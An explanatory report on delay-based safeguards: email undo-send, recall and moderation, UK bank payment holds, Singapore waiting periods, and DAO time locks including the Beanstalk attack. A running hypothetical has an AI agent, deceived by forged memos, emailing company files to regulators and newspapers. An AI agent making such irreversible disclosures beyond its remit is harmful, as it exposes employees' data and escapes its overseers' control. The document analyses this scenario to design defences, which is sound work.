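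Google says it would have notified UniSuper before any deletion UniSuper had requested. This deletion resulted from a blank field, so it triggered no notice, and UniSuper had no grace period in which to restore the private cloud. Like Railway's dashboard, Google's safeguards covered the usual way of deleting something but not the way the data was deleted.

In a sense, though, the deletion had been pending for a year. That was more than enough time to cancel it, but nobody knew it was scheduled. Google retired the internal tool in late 2023, months before the deletion, without discovering the expiry date the tool had left behind. After the incident, its staff checked every other private cloud of this type for the same problem and changed the system to prevent it from happening again.

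UniSuper recovered because it had backups. UniSuper and Google staff worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the private cloud and restore the applications and data. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote in May 2024 that the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google without a backup at another company. Google's account, published eight days later, contradicts this. Google also credited third-party backup software, but wrote that backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region had survived as well. Google has an interest in the milder version, but its account is also the more detailed of the two.

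The backups in Cloud Storage survived because the automatic deletion covered only the private cloud. If someone shut down a project that contained both the servers and the backups, Google Cloud would hold the project for 30 days, but the backups might be gone after seven. A company that relies on backups to survive a mistaken or malicious deletion therefore has to keep at least one copy outside the project, under an account that the agent cannot use.

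## Undo-send and other windows of seconds

A company cannot take back a secret once a stranger has read it, and email is one of the easiest ways to give one away. Email programs offer several ways to stop a message after the sender has pressed Send. Undo-send holds the message for a few seconds before it leaves, deferred sending holds it for minutes or hours, and message recall tries to delete it from the recipient's mailbox after delivery.

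### Undo-send

When someone presses Send in Gmail, a "Message sent" notice appears with an Undo button, but Gmail holds the message for a set number of seconds before sending it. Pressing Undo in that time turns the message back into a draft. Users can choose a hold of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The default is five, as Levine wrote in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). Once the hold ends, the sender cannot get the message back.

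Michael Leggett, a designer at Google, introduced Gmail's undo-send in March 2009 as an optional experiment. He had emailed the wrong Larry and wondered why he could undo almost anything in Gmail except sending. The feature "can't pull back an email that's already gone", according to *New in Labs* (2009), so it held each message for five seconds before sending it. If the user closed Gmail or the browser crashed during the delay, Gmail sent the message anyway. Google made undo-send an official setting in June 2015, though users still had to switch it on (Fortune, 2015).

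Outlook has a similar feature. Microsoft raised the longest hold in the new Outlook for Windows from 10 to 30 seconds in January 2026, according to its *Release notes for Outlook for Windows (new)*. On a Mac, users can choose a hold of up to 120 seconds.

Leggett theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. Internet News' *Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* presented this as a test result, but Leggett gave no data and said only that the feature had saved him several times. Google's later guide and help page contain no figures on how often people press Undo or how many notice a mistake too late. Microsoft has published figures for message recall, which people use after the message has gone out.

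### Message recall

Outlook's original recall feature sent a second message that instructed the recipient's copy of Outlook to delete the first. This worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open and had not yet read the original message. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives the success rate of this version as about 50% in one place and 40% in another.

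The version of message recall that Microsoft introduced in 2023 deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox on Microsoft's servers, even if the recipient has read it or moved it to another folder. If the mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Microsoft reported a success rate above 90%, based on use by its own employees, and later, in a reply under the announcement, put the rate at 98% of "millions" of recalled messages per day. These figures count deletions, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that the recipient may have read or printed the message first.

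Many people notice a mistake only after sending a message. Microsoft (2019) counted more than 800,000 recall attempts in a single day, when the old version of the recall feature was still in use. Without knowing how many messages were sent that day, we can't tell what share of emails people regret.

Recall does not reach copies that the recipient has forwarded by hand. Until this year it also worked only within the sender's organisation. In August 2026 Microsoft began to roll out recall between organisations, but it is off by default and works only if the recipient's organisation has listed the sender's as trusted, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). Messages to Gmail or other services outside Microsoft 365 still can't be recalled, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance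 Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). A regulator is unlikely to let the companies it supervises delete mail from its inboxes, so recall will probably never help with a mistaken report to a regulator.

The timing condition is different for recall. Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online* reports that senders can recall messages up to 365 days old by default, and that administrators can set this limit anywhere between five minutes and ten years. However, recall can protect a secret only until the recipient reads the message, and the sender can't choose or predict when that will happen. Undo-send gives the sender much less time, but it guarantees that the message hasn't arrived during that time.

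An attacker who controls an agent's mailbox could also use recall to remove the agent's earlier warnings from colleagues' inboxes, and the colleagues would be notified only if an administrator had turned on such notices. The system that enforces the delay should therefore send any alert about a pending order, using an account that the agent cannot access.

### Deferred sending

Classic Outlook lets users write a rule that keeps every outgoing message in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft. Users can also schedule a single message for later. The new Outlook for Windows still has scheduling, but as of March 2026 it had no rule for delaying all messages, according to an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2026).

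A deferred message may fail to leave on time. In one common configuration, Outlook keeps a scheduled message on the sender's computer, and Microsoft warns that the message will stay there if Outlook is not running at the set time. Someone who shuts his laptop on Friday evening may find on Monday that an urgent message never went out. This failure would protect him if he had written the message in response to a forged emergency.

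Deferral is weaker when the sender is convinced that he must hurry, because he can open a scheduled message and send it at once. The rule that defers all messages also allows exceptions, and if a user exempts messages marked as urgent, any staged emergency will trigger the exemption.

### Slips and deceptions

Leggett began his announcement by describing two kinds of regret. Sometimes he regretted a message the morning after. Undo-send was for the other times, when he noticed immediately that he had forgotten an attachment or had told the birthday girl that he couldn't come to her surprise party.

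A slip is a difference between what the sender meant to do and what he did. He already knows what he meant, so he can often spot the mistake by glancing at the sent message. Noticing it may take a second or two, and undoing the send takes one click. Both can fit into five seconds, and easily into thirty.

A deceived sender does exactly what he means to do. He can reread his email for the whole thirty seconds and find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the story he was told. Unless waiting by itself changes his mind, which is a question for experiments, he needs new information, and that rarely arrives within half a minute. He might still catch the fraud just after pressing Send by noticing a clue that was already on the screen, such as a misspelling in the "chief executive's" email address.

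In the Friday example, the memos' prediction cannot be proved wrong until the hour is over, and Gmail holds a message for at most 30 seconds. Under classic Outlook's two-hour rule, the message would still be in the Outbox when the deadline passed, leaving about an hour for someone to see that the fund was intact and delete the message. But the rule doesn't prompt anyone to check, and a sender who has moved on to other work probably won't think to.

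Undo-send also depends on the sender being fit to judge what he has just written. In 2008, according to Internet News, Google tried a feature that turned on automatically late on weekend nights to stop users from sending email while drunk. A similar schedule would not work for deception, which can happen at any hour.

### Reports to the police, the press or a regulator

If the agent in the Friday example emails the company's files to a regulator and a newspaper, deleting the emails later will not undo the disclosure once people have read the files, and they may already have copied or forwarded them. Even a successful recall can leave a copy behind, because Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, preserves messages recalled from mailboxes under a legal hold.

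A correction does not undo the disclosure either. If the company writes to the newspaper on Monday to explain that the memos were forged, the newspaper still has the employees' names and bank details. It also has reason to doubt the correction, since a company that really had robbed its pension fund would write much the same thing. Police who receive a false report may also act on it before any correction arrives.

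Undo-send offers little protection here because its button is meant for a person looking at the screen. On a Friday evening nobody may be watching the agent's outbox, and the deceived agent will not press the button itself. Some set-ups may not have a button. Google's instructions cover the browser and the Gmail app, so a company whose agent sends mail another way should check whether any hold applies, to avoid a gap like the one in Railway's API.

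An agent can also send messages faster than a person can stop them. Suppose it emails files to twenty newspapers, one message per second, and the email system holds each message for 30 seconds. An employee happens to be watching, reacts 15 seconds after the first message, and needs three seconds to cancel each one. The last message goes out 49 seconds after the agent submits the first, so he has 34 seconds, enough to cancel eleven. At least nine newspapers receive the files, and even one would have made the disclosure irreversible. The employee therefore needs a single control that freezes the whole outbox.

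Thirty seconds can be enough time for a program to check a message. Microsoft has announced an option for the new Outlook, called "Wait on Send", that holds a message until an automatic check for sensitive data has finished. It is off by default, and administrators can set how long Outlook waits before the sender can override the hold. A check like this could catch payroll records on their way to a newspaper, but it cannot verify the accusation in the message. If an agent described the supposed theft in its own words and attached no files, the message might pass.

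### Holding messages for a second person

A held outbox is a stronger arrangement. It holds the agent's messages and alerts a person who can stop them. Exchange Online can already do this for ordinary staff. An administrator writes a rule that selects certain messages, and the system holds each one in a separate mailbox and sends a moderator an approval request. The system delivers approved messages and notifies the sender of rejected ones, with an explanation if the moderator adds one.

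If the moderator does nothing, the request expires and the message is never sent, so the files stay inside the company even if the office is empty on Friday evening. Undo-send would let the message go out. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* gives the time limit for approval as two days. In practice, it varies between two and nine days because the system processes expired requests only once a week, according to Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online*.

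Moderation also brings in someone who has not spent the past hour reading forged memos. The moderator may still believe the agent's message, but has time to check it before deciding. Microsoft's *Streamlined Moderation Approvals, Now in All Outlook Clients* (2026) announced that moderators can now respond from any version of Outlook, including on their phones. This should shorten the notice time at weekends, but it also makes it easier for moderators to approve a message while away from their desks without checking anything.

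The delay slows ordinary correspondence. Internet News remarked in 2009 that a hold of more than five seconds could be irritating when most emails are fine. A held outbox also requires a person to review each message. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and the moderator spends 30 seconds on each, he spends an hour and forty minutes a day reading messages that are nearly all harmless. He will probably start to approve them without reading. Customers who write on Friday evening get their answers on Monday, and some of those answers will be useless by then.

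A company can delay fewer messages by holding only those that would do the most damage. A list of regulators, police forces and newspapers would catch some of these, but it would miss a journalist who uses a private Gmail address. Holding every message to an outside address the company has never written to would cover that case, but it would also delay first replies to new customers. Messages to colleagues can go out immediately, since a false alarm inside the company is far easier to correct. An attacker who already has access to a colleague's mailbox could still collect any files sent to it.

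A moderator can also use a held outbox to suppress a true report. If the finance department really is emptying the pension fund, and the moderator works there, he can reject the message and warn the others. Exchange Online allows a chain of moderators, each of whom must approve the message. This makes deception harder, because an attacker has to fool every moderator, but it also lets any one guilty moderator block a genuine report. For reports of wrongdoing, a company could instead send the approval request to two people in different departments and release the message if either approves. This protects better against a guilty moderator, but an attacker needs to fool only one of the two.

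## Bank holds on suspicious payments

Banks seldom recover the money that victims of APP fraud send. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that since refunds became compulsory in October 2024, sending banks in the UK have recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualify for one. Refunds shift the loss from the victim to the banks, but the fraudster usually keeps the money.

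Nearly all of this fraud goes through Faster Payments, the UK system that moves money between accounts almost instantly. A bank that suspects fraud therefore has to stop the payment before it leaves. It is better placed to do so than the moderator of a held outbox, who sees little more than the message. The bank may know that other customers have reported the receiving account, or that the account opened last week.

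UK law lets banks hold a payment for several days if they suspect fraud. Banks in Singapore impose waiting periods whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

### The UK rule

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the payer's bank normally has until the end of the next business day to get the money to the payee's bank. The Treasury considered this too short to investigate complicated frauds. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, extend the limit to the end of the fourth business day for some suspicious payments. The rule also applies to payment firms that are not banks.

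The hold applies to sterling payments that the customer has authorised and that take place entirely within the UK. Card payments are excluded because the payee initiates them. International payments and paper orders are also excluded. A sterling transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange's UK account appears to qualify, even though banks don't have to refund victims for such transfers.

The bank can use the extra time only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the order through fraud or dishonesty. It must establish these grounds by the end of the next business day, so it cannot use the extra time if it first becomes suspicious on the third day.

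The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the rule, and its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the test. Reasonable grounds need "an objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, since even customers with steady habits sometimes make one.

The FCA had planned to include a list of warning signs. Most of the respondents who commented on the list wanted it changed or removed, because it omitted important types of fraud and would soon be out of date. They also feared that banks would feel obliged to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list to protect legitimate payments. The FCA removed it. As a result, two banks may treat the same payment differently, but fraudsters have no official checklist to work around.

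A bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to pay, such as the police or the payee's bank. Once it establishes that it should pay, it must do so immediately, so it can't make every held payment wait the full four days. It also can't use the power to slow down a whole category of payments, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

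The bank must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from him. The deadline for this notice is also the end of the next business day. The FCA expects the bank to give enough detail for the payer to understand the risk. The bank must not tell him if doing so would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspect. The FCA says the bank should also not tell him if it suspects that he is involved in the fraud.

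The alert thus goes to the person the fraudster has deceived, but the bank can also refuse the payment, even if the payer still wants to make it. This is a large advantage over undo-send, where only the deceived sender can cancel.

### A payment ordered on a Thursday

Suppose a woman gets a call at ten o'clock on a Thursday morning from a man claiming to work in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that thieves will empty her savings account by tonight unless she moves the money to a "safe account". She orders a transfer of £9,000 to an account she has never paid before.

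| Day | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Thursday | Receives the order |
| Friday | Establish its grounds for suspicion and notify her by the end of the day |
| Saturday and Sunday | These are not business days and do not count |
| Monday and Tuesday | Pay as soon as its enquiries show that it should |
| Wednesday | Pay or refuse by the end of the day |

The size of the payment and the new payee give the bank a reason to investigate, but they may not be enough to justify a hold. On Thursday afternoon, the bank learns that another customer has reported the receiving account for fraud. It can cite that report as evidence, so it holds the payment and tells the woman why.

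On Friday her money is still there, so the caller's prediction was wrong. She can also call the number on the back of her card and ask whether the fraud department contacted her.

The FCA says that delayed money should stay in the payer's account and keep earning interest, but that the payer should not be able to spend it. Otherwise, the caller could have the woman send the £9,000 through another bank. The hold doesn't protect savings she keeps elsewhere, and he may try to get those next.

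Counting in business days also helps, because the hold can't expire over a weekend, as Railway's 48 hours can. A payment held on a Friday still has three business days left when the staff return on Monday. The weakest point is the Friday deadline for establishing suspicion, because if the report about the receiving account had arrived on Monday, the bank could not have used the extra time.

### Where the 72 hours come from

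The law lets banks delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order, three business days later than before. Press reports often give the limit as 72 hours. Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*, for example, describes a power to delay payments "by up to 72 hours". MoneyAge's *Banks given new powers to tackle threat of fraud* states more precisely that the law extends the permitted time by 72 hours, which matches the Treasury memorandum's wording, "up to a further 72 hours".

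For a payment ordered on a Monday, the old deadline is the end of Tuesday and the new one is the end of Friday, 72 hours later. For the Thursday payment, the weekend increases the gap between the two deadlines to 120 hours. The bank then has more than six days from ten o'clock on Thursday, and a bank holiday would add another day.

### When the time runs out

A bank may reach the last day of a hold without having learned anything new. The customer may not have returned its calls, or the payee's bank may not have replied. When some firms asked the FCA what to do in this situation, it answered that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment.

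Unlike the windows for cloud keys and moderated email, the rule sets no default outcome for when the time runs out. The bank has to decide whether to make the payment by the end of the fourth business day. This prevents a payment from going through just because nobody was paying attention, but the bank may have to guess if the evidence is still inconclusive.

The regulations also have no emergency exception. A payer can't shorten the hold by insisting that the money has to arrive today, so a fraudster gains nothing by coaching her to claim an emergency. A payer with a genuine emergency has to rely on the bank to check quickly. The FCA thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, in a branch or by phone.

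If the payer's bank sends the money, the payee's bank may still stop it from reaching the fraudster. The payee's bank can withhold an incoming payment if releasing it would breach money laundering or terrorist financing laws, or while circumstances outside the bank's control prevent it from working out whether it would. The FCA sets no number of days for this but expects the bank to act as quickly as practicable.

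### Interest, charges and the corporate opt-out

A bank that delays a payment is liable for any interest and charges the customer incurs as a result, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. If it holds a transfer to a credit card account and the card company charges a late fee, the bank must cover the fee. The Treasury intended this partly to encourage banks to use the power carefully.

The bank's liability is narrow and doesn't cover the profit a customer would have made on an investment if the money had arrived on time. Several firms asked about this before the rule took effect, and both the Treasury and the FCA confirmed it. The limit makes sense if the aim is to encourage banks to stop fraud, because a bank that owed customers these profits would hesitate to hold large payments, where fraud does the most damage. But it also means that an honest investor can lose much more money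 from a delay than the bank that held the payment.

Larger companies can agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to their payments, but consumers, charities and micro-enterprises cannot. The Treasury kept micro-enterprises under the rule because they lack bargaining power and can also fall victim to APP fraud. The opt-out suits a company that pays hundreds of suppliers and cannot risk an unexpected hold. But whoever negotiates the banking contract probably makes this decision, and a company that later lets an AI agent make payments may not remember that it gave up this protection.

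### Whether fraud has fallen

Frontier Economics found that APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in April to December 2023, after adjusting for the time of year. That reduction corresponds to £73m a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent through the system.

These figures do not measure the effect of the delay rule. The regulator had asked for an evaluation of two other policies, compulsory refunds and the publication of data on banks' fraud performance. Since 7 October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have had to split the cost of refunding most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The delay rule took effect 23 days later, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of compulsory refunds.

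The pattern of the decline suggests that refunds were important. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The delay rule gave every firm the same power, but compulsory refunds exposed the firms that handled the most fraud to the largest losses. Firms with poor controls also had the most room to improve, which could explain part of the pattern.

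The two policies may also reinforce each other, because a bank that has to refund victims has more reason to hold a suspicious payment. One firm told Frontier Economics that it introduced new controls mainly because of the refund requirement, including a system for holding and releasing risky payments. Its losses were around 50% lower than it had forecast. The firm introduced several other measures at the same time, so this doesn't show what effect the holds had.

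The Treasury's best estimate was that the delay rule would bring a net benefit of £115.5m over ten years, or about £11.6m a year. That is roughly a sixth of the £73m decline. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but even the government did not expect the rule to account for most of a decline that large.

### Why UK Finance reports a rise

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4m. This doesn't necessarily contradict Frontier Economics' finding that fraud fell, because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim makes the payment.

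The gap between the two dates can be long. Data on 594 investment frauds from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggest that victims take as long as 18 months on average to report them. Suppose a man sends money to a fake investment firm in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025 and has his claim closed in November. UK Finance includes his loss in its 2025 total, although he paid before either the refund requirement or the delay rule existed.

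Frontier Economics would date the loss to March 2024 but exclude it from its main estimate, which includes only frauds that victims reported within six months. Without this cut-off, the data would have shown too little fraud in the most recent months, because many victims had not yet come forward when the firms supplied their data in December 2025.

The totals also cover different payments. UK Finance's figure includes £76m lost from non-personal accounts, mostly held by businesses, and £116m sent abroad or through systems other than Faster Payments. As a check, Frontier Economics rearranged its data by claim date and left out investment fraud, and the resulting levels and trends broadly matched UK Finance's.

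Both reports can therefore be right, because losses from frauds that victims discover quickly have fallen while banks are still closing claims for older ones. But we still can't tell whether new investment frauds have become rarer, because many victims don't yet know they have been defrauded. Frontier Economics estimates that the annual fall would be £91m rather than £73m if these slower frauds had declined at the same rate. Nobody has yet been able to test that assumption.

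### How often banks use the delay

The best measures of whether the rule works would be the number of payments that banks delay, the share of these that turn out to be fraudulent, and the share of the fraudulent ones that banks stop. The FCA said in 2024 that it would first collect data from firms through its ordinary supervision, then consult on a permanent system. It expects banks to record the reason for each delay, how long it lasted, the value of the payment and whether they eventually made the payment. It does not appear to have published any results.

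In its technical report on the evaluation of the refund policy, Frontier Economics notes that firms provided no comparable data on how often they held payments, how many of their suspicions were wrong or how many legitimate payments they delayed. Firms did say they asked more questions and froze more payments. One said it held more payments at first, then resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments as it gained experience.

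The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, had anticipated this problem. In August 2024, the RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) rated the plan for monitoring the rule as weak and asked for more detail on the data the FCA would collect. The RPC also thought the assessment should have discussed alternatives to the three additional days. The assessment did not compare four business days with two or ten, though four may be a sensible choice.

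According to the same review, the Treasury estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments could raise a fraud alert, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments, with a best estimate of 0.12%. Frontier Economics counted around 35,000 fraudulent transactions a month, or about 420,000 a year. If the Treasury's figures are also annual, more than four in five alerts would concern honest payments, even if every fraudulent payment raised one.

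The bank can clear many alerts within minutes, and the law requires it to find reasonable grounds before it uses the extra days. That requirement matters because a bank that held every payment its software flagged would mostly delay honest customers.

### Flat delays in Singapore

Singapore's banks make customers wait 12 hours after certain changes to their accounts. The best-known wait applies to the digital token, the part of a banking app that approves transactions. A customer who activates a token on a new phone cannot immediately use it for high-risk steps such as adding a payee or raising a transfer limit. DBS, the country's largest bank, extended its waiting period in March 2026.

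The 12-hour delay applies to everyone who makes such a change, so a thief cannot avoid it by appearing trustworthy. Suppose he tricks a customer into revealing her login details and activates her token on his own phone at 11 p.m. The bank sends her an alert, and when she reads it at 7 a.m., she still has four hours to call the bank and lock the account. Without the delay, he could have added himself as a payee and emptied the account while she slept.

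Here the timing condition is easy to meet. The customer recognises the fraud as soon as she reads the alert, because she knows she didn't set up a new phone. Her notice time is eight hours and her response time is a few minutes. A longer delay would also protect someone who was on a long flight or had left her phone at home.

A separate hold applies when someone rapidly withdraws money from an account with a large balance, even if the bank has no evidence against the payee and the phone isn't new. It covers a case the 12-hour period misses, where the real customer uses her usual phone to send her savings to a fraudster. UK law would require the bank to find grounds for suspicion before delaying a payment up to the four-day limit, but for this hold the speed and size of the withdrawals are enough.

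If a large withdrawal triggers the hold, a fraudster who learns this can ask the victim for several smaller ones over a longer time. Frontier Economics found some evidence of this in the UK, where fraudsters appear to be encouraging victims to make several small payments instead of a large one. A hold triggered by suspicion has no fixed threshold, although the software that raises the alerts may have one.

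### Victims who are coached or deceived for months

Fraudsters often prepare their victims for the bank's questions. In the Thursday example, the caller could tell the woman that thieves have accomplices in the branch and that she must say the money is for a new kitchen. When the bank calls, she calmly gives this answer and asks why it is interfering. The bank has contacted the payer, as the rule intends, but her false answer makes the payment seem legitimate.

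The notice can also help the fraudster, because it gives the payer the reasons for the delay and a coached victim may read them to him over the phone. He then knows what the bank suspects and can supply an explanation or a new bank account that nobody has reported. Withholding the reasons would make this harder, but it would also deprive the victim of the facts most likely to change her mind.

A hold therefore works best against a coached victim when the bank checks facts that she and the caller do not control. The payee's bank can see who owns the receiving account, when he opened it and how quickly money leaves it. If the supposed kitchen fitter opened his account nine days ago and has already received transfers from six strangers, the bank should give her assurances little weight. Firms told the FCA that banks had no legal framework or shared system for exchanging information about delayed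 payments as customers submit them. Firms also told Frontier Economics in 2025 and 2026 that sharing data in real time remained difficult.

Singapore's 12-hour period offers less help here. The fraudster can have the victim make the change on Monday and the payment on Tuesday, and stay in touch with her in between. To her, the delay is a routine technical step, and the bank's alert only confirms what she has done. Her relatives could intervene during the period if she told them, but the fraudster will have advised her not to.

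Romance and investment frauds are even harder to stop with a hold. The victim may have messaged the fraudster every day for six months and watched her supposed profits grow on a convincing website. She probably set up her banking app long before they met, so a delay triggered by a new phone never starts. No deadline passes during a four-day hold, and if the returns he promised are months away, the wait gives her no new reason to doubt him.

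The Treasury nevertheless wanted to give banks time to "break the spell" for these victims. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff sometimes manage this by talking to the customer directly. Staff can show the customer evidence that a delay alone would not provide, such as the supposed fiancé's photograph on a stranger's website.

The reporting figures show that these frauds depend little on haste. If investment fraud victims take as long as 18 months on average to come forward, the time they take to notice the fraud is around a hundred times as long as the four-day hold. Extending the hold to eight days would make almost no difference to a victim who has to discover the fraud herself. In these cases the bank has to notice it for her, and under the UK rule it must do so by the end of the next business day.

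### Payments that escape the hold

Firms told the FCA that if they refused a payment while the victim still trusted the fraudster, the victim might send the money through a different provider. According to the FCA's guidance, the rule does not stop a bank from trying to dissuade her. But the hold ends once the bank refuses the payment, and she can then move the money.

A fraudster can also choose a type of payment the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates, using UK Finance data, that losses from international APP fraud on personal accounts rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. These losses had been fairly stable in the three years before. Neither the refund requirement nor the delay rule covers international payments, so fraudsters could be avoiding either one. Nobody knows how much of the rise comes from fraudsters switching to international payments.

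Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59m to £153m over the same two years. The delay rule is a less likely cause here, because the victim's first step is often an ordinary sterling transfer within the UK, which a bank can hold. The growth also began in 2023, before the rule existed. Once the money is converted to cryptocurrency, though, the victim can send it on without involving a bank.

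People can get around a hold on transfers by withdrawing cash. Cash withdrawals have reportedly risen in Estonia, which has a 2026 law on delaying suspicious payments. Fraudsters may have begun telling victims to withdraw the money and hand it to a courier, or honest customers may be withdrawing cash because they no longer trust their transfers to arrive on time. These explanations call for opposite remedies, so the rise alone is weak evidence about the law's effect on fraud.

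A hold can still be useful when it displaces some fraud to other routes. A courier has to turn up in person, which takes more effort than typing an account number and exposes him to arrest. A victim who has to visit a branch and ask for £9,000 in notes also meets a cashier who may ask why. But a fall in fraudulent transfers overstates the benefit if some of the money leaves by another route, so the £73m is hard to interpret. If all of the £39m rise in international fraud were displacement, which is unlikely, subtracting it would leave £34m.

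### The cost to honest payers

A New Zealand case involves a $500,000 purchase of gold. A bank that sees only the payment has good reason to suspect fraud and pause it, because the sum is large, the customer has probably never bought anything similar, and whoever receives the gold can carry it away. But the purchase may be legitimate, and the price of gold changes every day. If it rises by 2% while the bank investigates, an honest buyer has to pay another $10,000 for the same amount. Under the UK rule, the bank would owe the buyer any interest and late fees but not the $10,000.

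Delays can hurt businesses in other ways. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that a hold on a business account can disrupt payroll, supply chains or a property purchase. If a customer pays a shop directly from a bank account and the bank holds the payment, the shop may assume that the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

Even a short freeze can be serious for people who depend on online banking. A consumer organisation described a fraud victim who could hardly leave her home and relied on her online account, so the freezes and delays were themselves distressing. However, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms, told Frontier Economics that it received relatively few complaints about delays. Some customers who had complained were later grateful that the bank had intervened.

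Flat delays affect more people but are easier to plan for. Everyone in Singapore who replaces a phone has to wait 12 hours, though the great majority aren't being targeted by scammers. Because they can find out about the wait in advance, someone about to buy a home can set up his new phone the week before. A British buyer can't know whether his bank will find the payment suspicious. He can warn the bank and send the money several days early, but a coached victim could give the same warning, so the bank can't release the payment on his word alone.

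## Time locks in blockchain governance and their emergency exceptions

Much of the money on a blockchain sits in smart contracts, programs that hold funds and move them according to their code. They carry out any valid instruction, even a suspicious one that a bank's staff could refuse, and usually nobody can reverse the result. Developers combine smart contracts into lending services, exchanges and currencies, known as protocols. Protocols need updates, but anyone who can change a protocol's code can often take its money too. Many protocols therefore have a time lock, which delays every approved change for a fixed period. The pending change is public, so anyone can inspect it before it takes effect.

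### From proposal to execution

Many protocols leave these decisions to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes the usual procedure. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal, including the code that will run if it passes. After a short delay, the system records how many votes each member has, and voting opens, usually for several days. If a majority approves and enough members have voted, the proposal joins a queue and takes effect when the time lock ends.

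The survey gives the length of the time lock for 18 DAOs. Twelve of them wait two days, the longest wait is seven days, and one DAO doesn't wait at all. (The survey labels these figures as blocks, but they match the DAOs' own documentation only if they are seconds.)

While a change is pending, users can read its code and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* names this exit as one of the purposes of the delay. Withdrawals don't stop the change, but they need no one's permission and leave less for a thief to take. However, users can withdraw only their own deposits. The DAO's shared treasury stays behind unless the DAO has a procedure, usually a slow one, that lets a dissenting minority leave with its share.

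Some DAOs also appoint a guardian, an account or group that can cancel proposals. At Aave, a large lending protocol, six members of a group of ten can cancel a proposal, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). A guardian can abuse its power by blocking every decision it dislikes, but without one, a DAO may be unable to cancel a malicious proposal in time. ENS, which registers names for blockchain addresses, had this problem because a cancellation had to go through the same voting process as the malicious proposal. By the survey's figures, a vote at ENS takes more than six days, while the time lock lasts two. As a stopgap, ENS gave 3.8 million votes to a contract that can only vote against proposals.

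Few members are likely to notice a bad proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, only 5% of a DAO's tokens are used in a vote. In 2023 an attacker tested whether anyone was watching proposals at Synthetify, a protocol whose DAO had been inactive for months. Over two months he submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, each open for seven days. Nobody else voted on any of them, and he then submitted one that transferred the money to him.

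### The Beanstalk attack

Beanstalk was a protocol that issued the Bean, a currency intended to stay worth one dollar. Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes the protocol's two procedures for carrying out a proposal. Under the standard procedure, a proposal took effect after the full voting period. Under the emergency procedure, anyone could trigger a proposal once it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the voting power behind it, whether or not there was an actual emergency.

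On 16 April 2022, an attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, which gave him enough votes to submit two proposals. A little over 24 hours later, he took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. In that transaction, he deposited the borrowed money to gain votes, used them to trigger the emergency procedure, emptied the protocol and repaid the loan. The founders put his share of the votes at 67%, while Stephens put it at about 79%.

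The development team's statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), puts the theft at about $77 million. The better-known figure of $182 million also includes the value of the Beans, which the attack made almost worthless. Two days later the team was offering the thief a reward for returning 90% of the money, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022).

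The founders had seen both proposals during the 24 hours. On a public call held on the day of the attack and published by Beanstalk, they said these were the first proposals the development team had not known about beforehand. They found them "a little bit weird". One contained published code to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine. The founders thought the other was a duplicate and did nothing, because they believed the voting system was secure.

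Reading the second proposal would not have revealed what it did because, according to Stephens, it pointed to an address that held no code until shortly before the attack. The empty address was a reason for suspicion, and a protocol could reject any proposal whose code isn't available to read. That rule would not have blocked a 2023 proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. Voters there approved a proposal whose code was readable but allowed its author to replace it after the vote.

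The vote count also looked harmless, because the attacker gained his majority only in the final transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) identifies the lack of an effective time lock after the vote as a weakness. If the 24-hour delay had started after the vote, everyone could have seen that an unknown account had suddenly acquired two-thirds of the votes, a much clearer warning sign than a proposal that looked like a charitable donation.

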